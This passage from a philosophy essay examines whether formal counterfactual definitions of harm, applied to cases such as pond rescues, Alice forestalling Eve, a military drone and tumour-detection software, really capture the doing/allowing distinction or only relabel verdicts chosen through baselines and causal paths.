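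The benefits don't cancel the penalty because the rule gives them no extra weight. MacAskill and Mogensen give a case against adding such weight, which would make actively benefiting people count for more than allowing others to benefit them. You have the only vial of a drug, and you can either save one person with it or let someone else use it to save five. Obviously you should let the five be saved, which would be hard to explain if your reasons for saving someone yourself were strengthened as much as your reasons against killing.

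MacAskill and Mogensen also consider several ways of denying that distant harms count. James Lenman holds that we may ordinarily disregard effects that even a conscientious person couldn't foresee. But if this means ignoring anything below a certain probability, the same threshold would apply to a button that might kill one person and a button that might kill a million, which seems wrong. Others suggest that we don't do harm when it comes about through somebody else's free choice. Yet a trader who sells weapons to a murderous dictator seems to be involved in the harm, even if the dictator would have bought the weapons elsewhere. A third suggestion is that some link in such a long chain of events might be an absence of the kind that breaks a sequence on Woollard's account. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of a box containing a very complicated machine that will kill a member of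 the audience if you press a button. Pressing it would be doing harm, not merely allowing it, even though you don't know what happens inside the box.

Sitting still may not avoid the problem. As the man on Patient's chest shows, people can do harm by keeping still, and MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they aren't fully confident the argument requires immobility. In the formula, inaction does no harm only because it is the default. If the default were your usual weekly shop, staying at home would reshuffle the accidents and incur a penalty of 9,900λ. In such cases the rule favours whatever default the modeller has chosen.

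MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to accept a very demanding morality. An act aimed at improving the distant future, such as work to prevent a catastrophic pandemic, could have expected benefits large enough to outweigh the penalty, but buying groceries for your own enjoyment could not. On this view, people who believe in constraints can act only if they devote their lives to future generations, so they can no longer object that consequentialism asks too much.

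### When nobody's risk increases

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, thinks that a small restriction on the Doctrine removes the problem. She explores the view that the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it if the act doesn't increase anyone's *ex ante* risk of harm, meaning their risk before the outcome is known. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary seems to state this condition backwards.) In the example of the million people, everyone's risk is 1% whether or not you drive, so the extra weight λ doesn't apply and you may drive to buy your groceries.

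She supports the restriction with examples in her doctoral thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020). It is clearly wrong for Ann to put a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, from which it will probably fall onto the traffic. Now suppose a rock is already there and Ann replaces it with an identical one. The new rock will probably fall at a different moment and hit somebody else, but no driver is in more danger than before. Or suppose an official running an emergency vaccination programme has two stores of vaccine with the same proportion of contaminated vials, and uses the second because it involves less paperwork. Someone will almost certainly fall ill who would otherwise have stayed well, yet the official's choice seems permissible.

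MacAskill and Mogensen had already criticised a similar reply, using a case of Kamm's. A town considers buying an ambulance with a computer that will prevent the driver from braking for a pedestrian whenever stopping would mean that more than one patient on board dies. The ambulance would make everyone in the town more likely to survive, but buying it seems wrong for the same reason that it is wrong to drive over one person to save five.

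Unruh answers that we should look at the risk of each particular harm rather than a person's overall prospects. A company whose product increases the risk of one cancer and reduces the risk of another by the same amount is still accountable for increasing the first risk. Likewise, the ambulance increases everyone's risk of being run over, and the better chance of reaching hospital is a separate benefit. By contrast, a town that bought another ordinary ambulance and trained its drivers well enough to offset the added accidents would not increase anyone's risk of being run over.

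This is a promising reply, but it depends on how narrowly we describe the harm. If the relevant harm is dying early, the special ambulance reduces everyone's risk and the constraint no longer applies. If it is being hit by a driver who exists only because of your trip to the supermarket, your trip increases that risk from zero, and the paralysis returns. Unruh needs a description between these two, and a reason for choosing it that doesn't depend on the verdicts it gives.

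The arms trader is a problem for Unruh too. If the dictator would certainly buy the same weapons elsewhere, the sale doesn't increase anyone's risk, but it still seems to need a much better justification than profit. She suggests that we have these intuitions because, in real life, we can never quite rule out that the victims would have escaped if the agent had refused. That may explain some of our reluctance to excuse the trader. It seems less likely to explain all of it, because Franz's victim could not have escaped Hans, and Franz still seems to need as strong a justification as any other torturer.

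A modeller could build Unruh's restriction into the rule by applying λ to increases in each person's risk, one kind of harm at a time. Driving to the supermarket would then incur no penalty, if a road accident counts as the same kind of harm whoever causes it. Treatment 2 would still incur a penalty, twice as large as under the original rule, because the treatment increases a patient's risk of being killed by a drug from 0 to 0.2.

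## Whether the formal definitions only relabel the distinction

The penalty λ applies to whatever the baseline has already counted as harm. If a modeller picked the baseline because she thought that the pusher did harm and the jogger didn't, the calculation will agree with her, but it will give her no new reason to think so. Here is that worry as an argument:

1. The verdict depends on the baseline. With the same equations, the jogger's harm is 0 if the default is running past and 1 if it is attempting a rescue.
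2. The equations do not fix the baseline, since the pusher and the jogger have isomorphic models.
3. In practice, modellers fix the baseline by asking what the agent owed the victim, or what would count as doing nothing.
4. So the modeller puts the verdict in before she takes it out.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Beckers and colleagues accept both for their own definition, because the golf clubs and the waiter's tip have the same causal structure and telling the two cases apart requires "additional structure". The third step describes the published examples well. In the cases of the shop clerk, the doctor who ignores guidelines and the American waiter, the defaults all come from what someone was required to do or what people expected.

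This doesn't yet show that the formal definitions only relabel the distinction. Whether a man has trespassed depends on who owns the land, which a map of his route won't show, but we can find out who owns it without first deciding whether he trespassed. The argument needs the further premise that nobody can settle what the agent owed, or what would count as doing nothing, without first settling whether she did harm. That premise is false for the lifeguard, because we can read in his contract that he must rescue swimmers and then ask whether he does harm or allows it when he leaves one to drown.

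The charge of relabelling still holds against a modeller who chooses the default separately for each case. Suppose ten people have died, each because a different agent took one of two options, and each would have lived if the agent had taken the other. The harm is 0 if the default is what the agent did and 1 if it is the other option, so the modeller can produce any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of verdicts. Matching common opinion is then no evidence for her definition, because she could have matched any other opinion equally well. A default utility gives her the same freedom when the victims are different people, since she can set it above or below each victim's actual utility.

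### Which options the model includes

A modeller also chooses the possible values of each variable. Beckers and colleagues discuss Seana Shiffrin's example, in which Betty is drowning in a river and Veronica accidentally breaks her arm while pulling her out. Let *P* be 0 if Veronica leaves Betty in the water and 1 if she pulls her out and breaks her arm. If these are the only values, no alternative would have been better for Betty, so H2 fails and Veronica did not harm her.

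Now let *P* = 2 stand for a rescue that leaves the arm intact. H2 holds, so the verdict depends on the default utility. Veronica harms Betty if the default is the utility of being safe and uninjured, but not if it is no higher than the utility of being alive with a broken arm. Beckers and colleagues find a low default quite defensible, because getting out alive is presumably all that matters to Betty. They add that reasonable people might disagree about whether a gentler rescue was possible.

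In another case from Beckers and colleagues, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both, though he could also have left Batman alone. Let *T* be 0 if he sprays both eyes, 1 if he sprays one and 2 if he sprays neither. If *O* measures how well the victim fares, then *O* := *P* for Betty and *O* := *T* for Batman, and the actual value is 1 in both cases. The models are isomorphic. Yet Beckers and colleagues hold that the Joker harmed Batman. They use the utility of being unharmed as the default for him, but think we may reject that kind of default for Betty. Nothing in the two models explains the difference, but there may be a reason outside them, since Batman was fine before the Joker arrived and Betty was already drowning when Veronica did.

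H2 requires only that some alternative would have been better, so if the default utility stays the same, adding options can turn a harmless act into a harmful one but never the reverse. The car that steered Bob into a fence strictly harms him only if the options include alerting him, so its manufacturer benefits from a shorter list of options.

Part of their dispute is factual. Bob says he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back, and we could test on a track whether drivers can do that in time. The rest depends on whose options we list. The software may have had no way to alert Bob so late, but the people who wrote it could have given it one. If we list the manufacturer's options, we should presumably include building a slower car, or no car, and then nearly every injury the car causes satisfies H2. The formula of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares the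 action only with the default, so adding options doesn't change the result. The modeller instead chooses the default and the causal paths.

Using several models instead of relying on a single list would still require someone to decide which models are apt, meaning fit to represent the situation. McDonald explains that some theories count one event as a cause of another if at least one apt model meets their conditions, while others require every apt model to meet them. If we apply these approaches to harm and set a high default utility, the first counts Veronica as harming Betty if any apt model includes a gentler rescue, and the second does so only if every apt model includes one. McDonald points out that the two approaches need to rule out different models.

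### Which paths count

The clearest example of a modeller's freedom comes from the two stories in which Alice forestalls Eve, by stealing $1 from Bob before Eve can steal $2 or by shooting him before Eve can torture him to death. Let *E* be 1 if Eve is present, *A* be 1 if Alice acts, *V* be 1 if Eve carries out her plan, and *Y* be how well Bob fares, from 0 to 2. In a slightly shortened form, the equations for both stories are:

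*A* := *E*

*V* := *E* × (1 − *A*)

*Y* := *A* + 2 × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *V*)

The actual values are *E* = 1, *A* = 1, *V* = 0 and *Y* = 1. To find the total harm, we set *A* to 0 and recompute everything. Eve then carries out her plan, *Y* falls to 0, and Bob is worse off than he actually was, so the total harm is 0. To find the direct harm, we set *A* to 0 but hold *V* at 0. *Y* is then 2, so the direct harm is 1.

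Both stories therefore have a direct harm of 1 and a total harm of 0. Richens and colleagues use the direct measure for the robbery and the total measure for the shooting, and they acknowledge that neither measure alone gives both verdicts they want. They explain the switch by noting that Alice shot Bob precisely to stop Eve from torturing him, and they infer that the harm that matters morally takes Eve's plan into account.

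That reason is not itself a verdict, and it could be turned into a rule to use total harm whenever the agent acted to spare the victim something worse. But this rule gives the wrong answer in a case from Beckers and colleagues. A military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp, but it can't tell whether the people there are refugees or rebels who are about to massacre the refugees. It considers only what is best for the refugees and drops the bomb. The people in the camp turn out to be the refugees, and the rebels would have killed them all anyway. The rule selects total harm, which is 0, yet the drone plainly harmed the people it bombed.

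The switch seems unnecessary for distinguishing doing from allowing. Alice kills Bob in the second story, however good her reasons. The direct measure gives the right answer in both stories, and total harm can then help us decide whether she was justified.

But it would be a mistake to always ignore effects that pass through other people's choices. Suppose a woman hires a killer. Let *H* be 1 if she hires him, *K* be 1 if he kills, and *D* be 1 if the victim dies, so that *K* := *H* and *D* := *K*. If we hold *K* at 1, the victim dies whether or not she hires him, so her direct harm is 0.

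*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), which splits harm between causal pathways, openly treats these choices as normative. It says that there is often no single correct notion of harm, and recommends that practitioners consult domain experts, ethics reviewers and the people affected before choosing one. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but whether it answers the charge that the definitions only relabel the distinction depends on when practitioners choose. Those who choose a measure before they see the cases can learn something from applying it, but those who choose one case by case may just be recording what they already thought.

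### A comparison as an input

Richens and colleagues answer complaints about baselines and paths with an analogy to drug trials, where researchers also have to choose both. To illustrate the choice of paths, they imagine a badly designed trial in which untreated patients receive additional care. The treatment's total benefit includes the effect of losing that care, while its direct benefit leaves that effect out. They think most people who ask how beneficial the treatment is would want to know the direct benefit.

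This shows that relying on a comparison is not a defect in a measure. But a drug trial can report every comparison it makes and leave readers to use whichever they need. If we do that for the two ponds, the difference between the men disappears:

| Agent | Harm compared with what he did | Harm compared with his other option |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0 | 1 |
| Jogger | 0 | 1 |

Each man harmed his victim relative to one option and not relative to the other. The difference between them is which comparison matters, and the list of comparisons doesn't show that. Applying the Doctrine requires knowing which one matters, because the penalty λ has to multiply a single number.

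The trial's purpose also helps to select the comparison. Doctors want to know what to prescribe, so they need to know what the drug does apart from an accident in the trial's design. We could likewise say that we measure harm to find out how much justification an agent needs. But if a modeller chooses the comparison that gives the amount of justification she thinks the agent needs, she can't then cite the result in support of her view.

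The analogy is also limited on the medical side, because counterfactual harm depends on how the same patient would have fared otherwise, which no trial can show. Sawant and Stensrud point out that when outcomes have more than two grades, researchers often can't even tell whether a treatment does more harm than good in this sense without making assumptions that no experiment could test.

### Finding out what people disagree about

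Beckers and colleagues defend explicit inputs on different grounds. They think a model can show exactly what the parties disagree about, though they do not expect it to settle who harmed whom. For example, a hospital might use software that is more accurate overall than human doctors at finding tumours in brain scans. If the software misses an operable tumour and the patient dies, his family may compare his death with what would probably have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital may reply that using the software was the best policy, so the only relevant comparisons are with other outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Both sides may agree on all the equations but disagree about which outcomes to compare with his death.

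Stating the inputs does help here, because the two sides can stop arguing about how accurate the software is. It also helps in philosophy, because anyone can retrace the steps in a structural causal model. Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg denied that there was causation of the relevant kind in a case very similar to Bob's crash. They had not defined causation, so Beckers and colleagues could not work out how they had reached that verdict.

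However, a model can also misrepresent what people disagree about. Beckers and colleagues represent a dispute about euthanasia as one about the patient's default utility. But two people may agree that a patient in great pain is better off dead and still disagree about whether her doctor may kill her. Changing the default utility would misrepresent their disagreement as one about her welfare.

Even correctly identifying the source of a disagreement does not resolve it. Suppose one person thinks the jogger's default is to run past, and another thinks it is to attempt a rescue. This explains why their scores differ, but someone who wanted to know whether the jogger did harm now has to ask which default is right.

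### Fixing inaction in advance

If a modeller fixes one rule for the baseline before looking at the cases, she no longer has 1,024 patterns to choose from. Suppose the default is always inaction, meaning keeping still. This rule separates the Joker from Veronica, although their models are isomorphic. Had the Joker done nothing, Batman would have been at 2 instead of 1, so the harm is 1. Had Veronica done nothing, Betty would have been at 0, so the harm is 0. The modeller needs to know which value stands for inaction to apply the rule, but not which of the two is a villain.

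She has to choose which harm to measure. If *O* records only whether Betty's arm is broken, Veronica counts as doing harm, because doing nothing would have left the arm intact. That also seems right, since she did break the arm, though saving Betty's life justified it.

This rule sometimes contradicts our judgements, which is the best evidence that it does more than relabel them. It implies that nobody can do harm by keeping still, but the man who suffocates Patient by sitting on her chest does exactly that. If the rule were just to choose whichever default gave the accepted verdict, it couldn't have such counterexamples.

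The modeller can fix a rule for paths in the same way. For instance, she might hold other people's behaviour at its actual value only if they did nothing. With inaction as the default, Alice does harm in both of her stories, since Eve did nothing in either. The drone harms the refugees, because the rebels did not attack. The woman who hires a murderer does harm, because the murderer acted and so the modeller lets his behaviour change. The officer on the riverbank scores 0, because he took the default action.

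Suppose a man ties up a lifeguard while a swimmer is drowning. Let *M* be 1 if he ties her up, *R* be 1 if she rescues the swimmer, and *D* be 1 if the swimmer dies, so that *R* := 1 − *M* and *D* := 1 − *R*. Because the lifeguard did not rescue the swimmer, the rule holds *R* at 0. The swimmer then dies whether or not the man ties up the lifeguard, so his score is 0. Someone who agrees with Rickless that removing a barrier is always a way of allowing harm might accept this score. Anyone else will find that the rule, applied as stated, gives the wrong result.

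Some engineers already measure harm against a fixed comparison. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) concerns software that helps an expert classify something by narrowing down the possible answers. The comparison is what the expert would have decided alone. A user sets a limit on the average harm, and the method looks for settings that keep the average below that limit.

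Suppose the hospital applies such a rule to 1,000 patients with operable tumours. Doctors alone would find 900 of the tumours. The software finds 950, including 80 that doctors would have missed, but it misses 30 that they would have found. The average harm is 30/1,000 = 0.03, so the software fails if the limit is 0.02, even though it finds 50 more tumours than doctors would. If the hospital adopted the rule in advance, it can't answer the dead man's family by switching to a comparison on which nobody was harmed.

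A fixed rule can still be a bad one. "Compare each new drug with current practice" is also a fixed rule, and the hospital in Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example followed it to a drug that was worse for most patients than no treatment. But we can discover this by calculation, whatever we thought of the drugs beforehand.

### Using duty instead

A modeller could also adopt the rule that the default is always what the agent ought to have done. This rule fits many verdicts about *harm*, including those about the golf clubs. But it distinguishes conduct that breaches a duty from conduct that doesn't, rather than doing from allowing.

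Parents who don't feed their child breach one of the strictest duties anyone has. If the default is feeding her, the harm is 1, the same as if they had poisoned her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an appalling case of letting someone die, although Colombo finds it reasonable to say that such parents do harm.

Killing in self-defence causes the opposite problem. Suppose a woman is permitted, but not required, to kill a man who is attacking her with a knife. Both options are consistent with her duties, so her duties don't determine which is the default. If the modeller breaks the tie by comparing her permissible act with itself, the harm she does is 0. But she killed him, and the fact that she was permitted to is no reason to deny it.

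The numbers in the table measure the harm to the person who dies. The duty column is based on the assumptions that the jogger ought to attempt a rescue and that the default for permissible conduct is that conduct itself.

| Case | Default is inaction | Default is duty | Usual classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man pushes the stranger in | 1 | 1 | Does |
| The jogger runs past | 0 | 1 | Allows |
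| Parents let their child starve | 0 | 1 | Allows (disputed) |
| A woman kills her attacker | 1 | 0 | Does |
| Agent stays on Patient's chest | 0 | 1 | Does |
| A distracted driver doesn't swerve | 0 | 1 | Does |

Inaction gives the usual classification in four of the six cases and duty in three, but these totals mean little because they depend on the choice of cases, and the mistakes are more informative. Inaction fails when an agent does nothing but their body, or a car that we treat as an extension of it, does the damage. Duty fails when an allowing is wrong or a doing is permissible, and any account of the distinction has to be able to represent wrong allowings and permissible doings.

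The duty rule has a worse problem. A lifeguard's contract specifies what he must do, but no contract covers the mountain rescuer who can reach the hospital only by pushing a boulder at a trapped man. To set her default, the modeller has to know whether she may push it. The Doctrine was supposed to help us decide this, and the calculation with λ was supposed to represent it. The original charge is correct in this case, since the modeller has to put the answer into the model before the model can produce it.

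### A partly moral concept

Colombo would deny that a moral input is a defect. She adopted Hitchcock's networks partly because they take norms into account and allow verdicts to vary with the context and the person judging. If the ordinary concept of doing harm is partly moral, as some experiments suggest, a model without moral inputs will describe a different concept. Cushman and his colleagues, who ran some of those experiments, did not regard their findings as a special problem for the distinction between doing and allowing. They pointed out that moral appraisal also affects how people apply the concepts of causation and intentional action.

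This is a good reply if the aim is to describe how people classify conduct, and researchers could test it. They could ask one group what the doctor in a story ought to do, and another whether he ended the patient's life or allowed it to end. If the first group's answers, used as defaults, predicted the second group's verdicts, the model would have explained something, because nobody would have chosen the defaults to fit those verdicts.

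It is a weaker reply on behalf of the Doctrine. If "doing harm" partly means breaking a strict duty, then doing harm is harder to justify partly because breaking a strict duty is harder to justify than not breaking one, which critics of the Doctrine never denied. A model could therefore reproduce the ordinary concept perfectly and still give Bennett or Kagan no reason to change his mind.

Not every moral input has this effect. Who owns a safety net is at least partly a moral question, but answering it doesn't settle how hard it is to justify taking the net away. A critic can agree about who owns the net and still deny that taking the victim's net is harder to justify than taking one's own.
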